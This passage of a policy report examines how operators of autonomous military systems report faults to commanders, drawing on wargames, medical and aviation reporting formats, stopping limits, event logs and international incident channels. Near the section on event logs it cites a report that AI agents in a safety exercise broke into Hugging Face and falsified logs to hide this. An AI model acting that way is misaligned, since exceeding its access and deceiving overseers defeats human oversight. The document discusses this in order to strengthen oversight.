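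Now suppose the leaders can wait a day for investigators, and the delay does 2 units of harm. If the investigators find the right cause with probability *r*, the expected harm from waiting and then following their advice is 2 + 10 × (1 − *r*). This is less than 5, the expected harm from acting on the leaders' first guess, only when *r* is above 70%. If the investigators are right two times in three, waiting is slightly worse.

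Real leaders can usually do something useful before they know the cause. Smith and colleagues' players wanted a plan for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised systems. Shutting a weapon down would limit the harm from many malfunctions or takeovers. But it would be the wrong response if the weapon had correctly detected an attack, so leaders would still need to know whether the ship could defend itself by other means.

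#### What the exercise can and cannot tell

Robot Insurgency supports the idea that an uncertain cause makes it harder to agree on a response, but it is weaker evidence about what leaders would choose. Its designers wanted to find out which questions and plans the crisis would bring up. They gave all four groups the same scenario, so the results can't show whether groups that knew the attacker from the start would have acted sooner or more aggressively. The players also considered who had launched a cyberattack, whereas an operator whose boat behaves unexpectedly may not know whether there has been an attack.

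More evidence may come from the series that the exercise belongs to. Girven, writing for the team that runs the series, counted 52 sessions across nine scenarios in about a year. Smith and colleagues plan to look for trends once they have enough runs of a single scenario. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, used a similar mixture of explanations in the exercise described in its *Responding to the Unknown*. Players received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company, followed by signs of foreign interference.

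### Can a wargame show what real leaders would do?

All this evidence comes from wargames, where players face no real consequences and may take risks that they would avoid in a real crisis. In the Stanford game, Lin-Greenberg's game and the 580-player game, they also responded to a script rather than a live opponent. Lin-Greenberg accepts that wargames are not predictive. A game can show that a decision is plausible, but the course of a real crisis would also depend on chance and on the people in charge.

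Experimental wargames partly answer the objection because researchers mainly use them to compare groups. Suppose that 60% of teams use force in one version of a game and 35% in another, and that the artificial setting has raised both figures by 15 percentage points. The true figures would be 45% and 20%, but the difference would still be 25 points. A researcher could therefore identify what makes leaders more likely to use force even if the game misjudges how often they would.

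This reply works only if the artificial setting affects both groups equally, and in Schneider and colleagues' game it might not have. The game tested whether leaders who feared losing control of their nuclear weapons would use them early, and that fear is hard to reproduce in a three-hour session. Real leaders might panic where the players became cautious. The finding that overconfidence is dangerous seems more reliable, because players can become overconfident without being afraid.

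Schneider and colleagues argue that games are at least more absorbing than surveys. When they gave the same scenario to players in an online version of the game and to people taking a survey, 97.5% of the players answered questions about it correctly, compared with 73% of the survey respondents. This is good evidence that the players paid attention, but a person can follow a scenario closely without feeling what a leader would feel. Teams playing the game also have to argue about their choices, as real advisers do, and notes of those arguments can show the reasons for them.

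The results also depend on who plays. Lin-Greenberg's players all had military experience, and he points out that elected officials might care more about public opinion. The Stanford sample leaned towards an American perspective, so it is a poor guide to how Chinese leaders would respond to the deaths of their own citizens.

Lin-Greenberg held his games in 2017 and published the first results in January 2019, in *Game of Drones*. That June, Iran shot down a US Navy drone that cost $130 million. The United States responded with a cyberattack but did not bomb Iran. President Trump said that it would have made "a big, big difference" if someone had been aboard. The games had led Lin-Greenberg to expect this kind of decision, though one case cannot validate his method and Trump may have had other reasons.

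No comparable real event has tested the Stanford game's findings. Its players could also trust the facts in their briefing, which commanders often cannot do. On the Vincennes, for example, Captain Rogers's own crew gave him a false altitude.

Researchers could use existing methods to test how an uncertain report affects leaders' decisions. Lin-Greenberg has suggested a game in which some teams learn that an airstrike disabled a power station, while others learn that a suspected cyberattack did. In a version of the Stanford game, every team could face the same dead fishermen and the same Chinese response, but some would hear that the weapon had failed and others only that it had fired for unknown reasons.

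## What would make these reports more useful?

A commander who hears only that a weapon fired for unknown reasons needs more facts, and the operator probably has some of them. Hospitals and airlines have tested several ways of getting such facts to the person in charge. No published trial appears to have tested any of these methods with operators of autonomous systems reporting to a commander, so most of the evidence comes from other kinds of work.

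### A fixed order for the first report

The cheapest remedy is for every operator to report in the same order: what they observed, what they infer and how surely, what they have tried, what is at risk, and when they will report again. For the stray patrol boat, "it has gone rogue" would become this:

| Part | What the operator says | What the commander can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | "Boat three turned east out of formation at 14:06. Radar has it at 18 knots, eleven minutes from the fishing harbour." | Warn the harbour |
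| Inferred | "Probably software or a wrong setting. I can't rule out a takeover, maybe one chance in eight." | Ask whether other units have trouble |
| Tried | "I sent a recall and a stop. It hasn't acknowledged either, and it isn't slowing. I haven't tried the emergency shut-off." | Order the shut-off |
| At risk | "People in the harbour, and the other five boats run the same software." | Decide whether to recall the five |
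| Next report | "I'll call again in one minute." | Leave the operator alone until then |

This is just under 80 words and takes about half a minute to say. A commander with eleven minutes has time to hear it. On the Gettysburg, where about a minute passed between detection and the first launch, an operator might have had time to say only the first line, so that line should always include the time left.

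Keeping the first two parts separate is especially useful when a machine seems to have a personality. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical supply vehicle that keeps following a platoon's sergeant. The soldiers could easily conclude that it has bonded with the sergeant, although a quirk in its programming actually makes it favour a familiar beacon. Reporting that "It follows the sergeant's beacon unless we tell it otherwise" would give an engineer a specific behaviour to investigate.

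The best evidence for fixed formats comes from medicine. In many hospitals, nurses who telephone a doctor about a patient follow a format called SBAR (situation, background, assessment, recommendation), which the American health-care company Kaiser Permanente adapted from the US Navy's submarine service. *The teaching of a structured tool improves the clarity and content of interprofessional clinical communication* (Marshall, Harrison and Flanagan, 2009) describes an experiment in which medical students telephoned for help in a simulated emergency. Students who had learned a version of SBAR passed on about 17 of the facts on the researchers' list, while the others passed on about 10.

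The benefit to patients is less clear. *Impact of the communication and patient hand-off tool SBAR on patient safety* (Müller, Jürgens and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 11 studies, only three of them controlled trials. Of the 26 patient outcomes measured, eight improved significantly, 11 improved with no statistical test reported, six did not change significantly and one got worse. The reviewers called this moderate evidence and thought it was strongest for telephone calls, the closest thing in medicine to an operator's report.

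A larger study, *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014), examined I-PASS, another format, which doctors use to hand over patients at a change of shift. Across 10,740 admissions at nine hospitals, errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and the handovers took no longer. But the hospitals also trained their staff and gave them feedback, and there was no control group, so the format may account for only part of the improvement.

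Operators may also be tempted to fill in a space for the cause even when they don't know it, so they should know that "I don't know why" is a complete answer. SBAR's recommendation step is worth borrowing too, because an operator who thinks the other boats should come back may otherwise never say so.

### Repeating orders back

Airline pilots repeat a controller's instructions so that the controller can catch mistakes. *An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1993) examined recordings from American control centres and found mistakes in these repetitions for fewer than 1% of messages, though controllers failed to correct some of them. Repeating may also help the listener remember. *Read-back improves information transfer in simulated clinical crises* (Boyd, Cumin and colleagues, 2014) found that anaesthetists were much more likely to know a fact later if they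 had read it back. Some of that difference may arise because people who are listening carefully are more likely to repeat what they hear.

Reading a message back takes a few seconds, but two people can agree on its wording and still understand it differently. At Tenerife in 1977, a KLM crew read back their route clearance and added that they were "now at take-off". The controller thought they were waiting on the runway, but the captain had already started his take-off run. The collision that followed killed 583 people.

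Operators of autonomous boats should therefore do more than repeat the order. They could add the boat's current mode and what the boat will do as a result. The Patriot officer needed this kind of information before the F/A-18 shootdown. This would not prevent every mistake. The operator on the dock in June 2025 sent the unlocking message by accident, so there was probably no order to repeat.

### Training people to speak up

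In December 1978, a United Airlines crew circled near Portland, Oregon, while the captain dealt with a landing-gear problem. The first officer and flight engineer saw the fuel running down and mentioned it, but never told him bluntly that they had to land. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. In 1981, United began training whole crews to communicate, and other airlines followed with similar courses, called crew resource management.

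*Team Training in the Skies* (Salas, Burke and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 58 published accounts of this training. Crews generally liked it, learned from it and behaved more as their instructors wanted. The review could not establish whether it made flying safer. Airline crashes are so rare that an airline would struggle to show an effect from its own record.

Even after decades of such courses, many people stay silent. Bienefeld and Grote (2012), in *Silence That May Kill*, asked 1,751 crew members of a European airline about occasions when they had a safety concern. The crew members had spoken up only about half the time. Their reasons for staying silent included fear of punishment and fear of damaging a working relationship.

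Forceful backup and a questioning attitude were established principles of the US Navy's nuclear-powered fleet long before investigators found forceful backup lacking on the Gettysburg, so telling sailors about the principle is unlikely to be enough. The Navy does not appear to have published any measure of whether sailors now challenge their officers more readily, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge what it has changed since. The Navy could measure this cheaply by planting a wrong track in an exercise and timing how long somebody takes to correct the captain.

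A captain under missile attack cannot discuss every doubt, and some challenges will be wrong. Crews can make challenges less disruptive by limiting each one to one fact and one request, such as "That track is slow and at 2,000 feet. Hold fire."

### Agreeing beforehand when to stop

If the commander has already decided how far a boat may stray, nobody needs to know why it is straying. Similarly, safety staff at rocket ranges set limits around the flight path before a launch and destroy a rocket that crosses them, whatever the cause.

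A patrol boat's limits might require it to cut its engine if it comes within a mile of the harbour, goes more than 200 metres outside its assigned area, or loses contact for 20 seconds while outside that area. The boat or a separate shut-off device aboard it has to apply these limits, because an operator cannot enforce them on a boat that isn't accepting commands.

#### Signing a directive in advance

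In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), Devitt proposes an "advance control directive" for periods when people cannot communicate with a machine or intervene. She takes the idea from advance care directives, in which patients record which treatments they would want if they became unable to decide.

The commander would first work through simulations with lawyers, engineers and operational experts. They would slow down a fast system, such as an automated cyber defence, and speed up a slow one, such as a long undersea patrol, so that a person could follow each decision. The commander would then sign a directive covering:

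- the machine's abilities and weaknesses, and the conditions it can work in
- the missions it may carry out, and the laws that apply
- the commander's goals and tolerance for risk
- which actions the manufacturer answers for and which the commander does
- safety procedures, recovery of a damaged machine, and the records it must keep

Once contact resumes, the machine hands over its record of what it did.

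Devitt raises a serious problem with her own analogy. Plenty of evidence shows that care directives fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes in ways nobody planned for. She replies that designers can restrict a machine to functions for which planning does work, and that the machine's preferences won't change. Her reply is convincing for a limit such as distance from a harbour, but less so for decisions about targets, because an enemy will try to create situations the planners did not expect.

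She also argues that commanders cannot be morally responsible for a directive they signed with only part of the relevant information. That would include a commander who has never heard about a known software fault, so directives depend on the slow reports as well as the urgent ones. The watch would also need the stopping limits on a single card, because nobody can search a long legal document in eleven minutes.

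#### When the machine cannot report back

Hepworth and colleagues base their version on mission command, in which commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and why, and let them work out how. They argue that constant human control removes much of the benefit of autonomy and fails when an enemy jams the communications link.

In their invented example, a commander sends an uncrewed ground vehicle to take an unconscious soldier to surgery. The commander picks one of three routes and tells the vehicle to report at once if its risk of detection rises above normal limits, and to send a recommendation if leaving the route would add more than 5% to the journey time. The vehicle repeats the mission, route and limits before setting off.

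Dust on the track slows the vehicle, which adds 2–3%, so it informs the commander and carries on. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle sends a message, but it doesn't get through, so the vehicle takes the detour without a reply. The commander learns of this partway through and approves.

Hepworth and colleagues treat this as a success, because a good human subordinate would have done the same. But the order did not cover a failed message, so the vehicle's software in effect determined which limits still applied. An operator who saw the vehicle leave its route without permission and got no answer from it could reasonably report that it had gone rogue. One more sentence in the order would have helped: "If you can't reach me, take any detour up to 10%; beyond that, stop under cover." The commander would then have known what the vehicle was probably doing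 while it was out of contact.

#### Will people respect the limits?

Airlines tell pilots to abandon a landing if the aircraft is not stable by a set height, whatever the reason. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Flight Safety Foundation, 2017) reports that crews do so in only about 3% of unstable approaches. Most of the other landings end safely, so pilots probably learn that the limit is stricter than necessary.

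Operators could come to think the same about a boat's limits. If a group of boats has one dangerous runaway in 1,000 hours at sea, and a tight limit stops a boat by mistake once every 100 hours, crews will see about ten needless stops for each necessary one. Somebody will then want to switch the limit off. A looser limit causes fewer needless stops but lets a runaway boat travel further. Stopping can also be dangerous, as the boats that idled in May 2025 showed, so the order should also specify where a boat may stop and who will collect it.

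### Looking for failures before fielding

Some reports are bad because nobody could have read the display correctly. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) describes a way to find such problems during design. All three authors work for the engineering firm Synoptix.

Analysts first draw a diagram of what the person and the machine each observe, decide and do. They mark every point where information passes between the two, then ask how each exchange could fail. They also ask whether people will use the output as the designer intended. Finally, they trace the causes and effects of each failure. Six of their questions are about the machine's output. The patrol boat examples in this table are invented.

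| Question | What it might reveal about a patrol boat's display |
|---|---|
| Accuracy: how often is the output acceptable? | The position is good at sea and poor near harbour walls |
| Bias: do the errors follow a pattern? | The display always puts the boat too far from shore |
| Variability: does the same input always give the same output? | Two identical restarts produce different warnings |
| Stability: can a small change in input greatly change the output? | The link light flickers between red and green |
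| Uncertainty: does the system show how sure it is? | A position from a failing sensor looks as firm as any other |
| Robustness: does performance decline gradually in unfamiliar conditions? | The camera copes with rain, then fails without warning in fog |

A flickering light could lead an operator to report that the link is down and, ten seconds later, that it is up. Larwood and colleagues suggest hysteresis, which means using one signal-strength threshold to turn the light red and a higher one to turn it green. If the thresholds are 45% and 55%, small changes around 50% no longer affect the light.

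Their worked example is a fictional tool that recommends a landing order to air traffic controllers. The example draws on a real incident in December 2023, when a busy controller missed a chance to land an aircraft sooner after it had declared a fuel emergency. One possible failure is that the controller cannot understand a recommendation. The analysts trace this failure back to two possible causes, unusual data or a landing order that keeps changing. They also trace it forward to its effects, and find that the controller might start ignoring the tool or might accept its advice without understanding it.

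Larwood and colleagues report no field test of their method and say their list of questions is not exhaustive. The method takes analysts' time, and a software update could make some of their work out of date. It can find only the failures that somebody thinks to ask about. An analyst who asked how the GARCs' unlocking message could go wrong might well have thought of someone sending it too early, but that is easy to say after the accident. The example's diagram also ends at the operator. If it included the commander, analysts could ask whether the operator's report could fail too.

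### Event logs and protected reports

Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, want each anomaly in a machine's logic, sensors or behaviour to produce a signal that a person will recognise in time to act. They also want a continuous record of what the system did, how it reached its decisions and what its operators entered. Their paper is an opinion piece and includes no trial. The record would help most with reports made after the event, since an operator could send investigators the log instead of an account from memory.

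Commanders may object to data recorders, as American commanders did when they refused them for their Patriots in 1991. An autonomous system might also alter its logs, so engineers should keep a copy where the system cannot change it. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

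People need a safe way to report things that logs don't capture, such as a near miss caused by their own mistake. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

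The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them, so in 1976 NASA took over the scheme, which became the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes names from the reports. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents.

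Aviation staff have since sent in some two million reports, which is good evidence that people will describe their own mistakes to somebody they trust. The reports don't show how many accidents the scheme has prevented. They also can't show how common a fault is, because people choose whether to send them, so a rise in reports might mean that faults have increased or that people trust the scheme more.

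A similar scheme for autonomous systems would have to accept reports from contractors, who often see a fault first, and cover boats and aircraft, which the Navy now handles under separate safety manuals. Some commanders would worry that the scheme protected careless operators, but they could exclude deliberate violations, as the FAA does.

### What current rules require

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), counts a perceived loss of intended function as a failure, with possible causes ranging from human error and software mistakes to jamming and cyberattack. An operator can therefore report a failure without knowing its cause. The directive also requires a stopping condition set in advance. If a weapon can't complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or ask the operator for further input. But the directive is mainly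 about design, testing and approval, and it doesn't specify what an operator should tell a commander.

Annett and Giordano consider the 2023 edition of Directive 3000.09 dated and want a review every two or three years. In June 2026, President Trump issued a memorandum on AI in national security. Edwards (2026) reports in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* that the memorandum directs the secretary of war to update departmental policy, but this does not establish that 3000.09 itself has changed.

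The Pentagon changed its guidance on choosing targets in April 2026 without announcing the change. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the new text foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says that a person currently initiates the action. If AI begins to do so, a commander may first learn of both an action and its failure from an operator's report.

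Britain's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), covers all military AI, not only weapons. It requires defence organisations to manage risks throughout a system's life and to appoint senior officers responsible for the organisation's use of AI. Operators should therefore have someone to send a report to when a problem is not urgent. As with the American directive, units still need a local procedure for the first minute of an emergency.

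International rules are weaker still. On 5 September 2026, the 128 states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed on a text on autonomous weapons in Geneva. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* describes the text as non-binding and says the United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to binding international rules. The conference did not immediately publish the text, according to Watson's *Uno erzielt Fortschritt bei Einschränkung von «Killer-Robotern»* (2026), so early accounts of its contents came largely from campaigners.

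Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that the negotiating text affirms the need for human control and judgment, and restricts systems that cannot comply with international humanitarian law. Negotiators removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. These qualities matter for fault reports because operators need predictability to recognise that a machine is misbehaving, and investigators need traceability to find out why.

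Human Rights Watch hoped that a conference in November would open negotiations on a binding treaty, which 76 states supported. The convention works by consensus, so any state can block an agreement. According to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules.

### Reports between states

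If an autonomous boat strays into another country's waters, that country's commanders need a report too. In *AI and International Stability*, Horowitz and Scharre (2021) proposed an international agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems. They modeled it on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which the American and Soviet navies set rules for ships and aircraft operating close together, exchanged information about collisions and met every year to discuss problems.

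The same two countries' 1971 agreement on preventing accidental nuclear war is an even closer precedent for an uncertain report. It required each to notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised "or any other unexplained incident" that might involve a nuclear detonation and could risk nuclear war. A government therefore did not have to find the cause before reporting the incident.

A government could describe an attack as a malfunction. A claim of malfunction would be easier to believe if the government also recalled its other boats with the same software, because an attacker would not want to give them up.

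The United States and China agreed at a summit in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents. AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) quotes the White House's announcement, and Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed the plan. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the channel would let the two governments alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

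Neither government had publicly defined a serious incident. Analysts told VOA that it could include an AI agent getting into another country's computers without permission, or an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said both leaders should quickly hear about anything affecting nuclear command systems. These examples mostly concern software on computer networks, and it is unclear whether a stray naval drone would count.

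Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the US and Chinese governments would each first have to make their major AI companies report serious incidents at home. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other about incidents, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel between them. Armed forces would face the same problem, because Washington cannot warn Beijing about a problem with an autonomous boat if the boat's operator has not reported it.

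EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November, just before talks in Shenzhen, that it was unclear from public statements who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The other side must also be willing to answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the American defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, but China declined.
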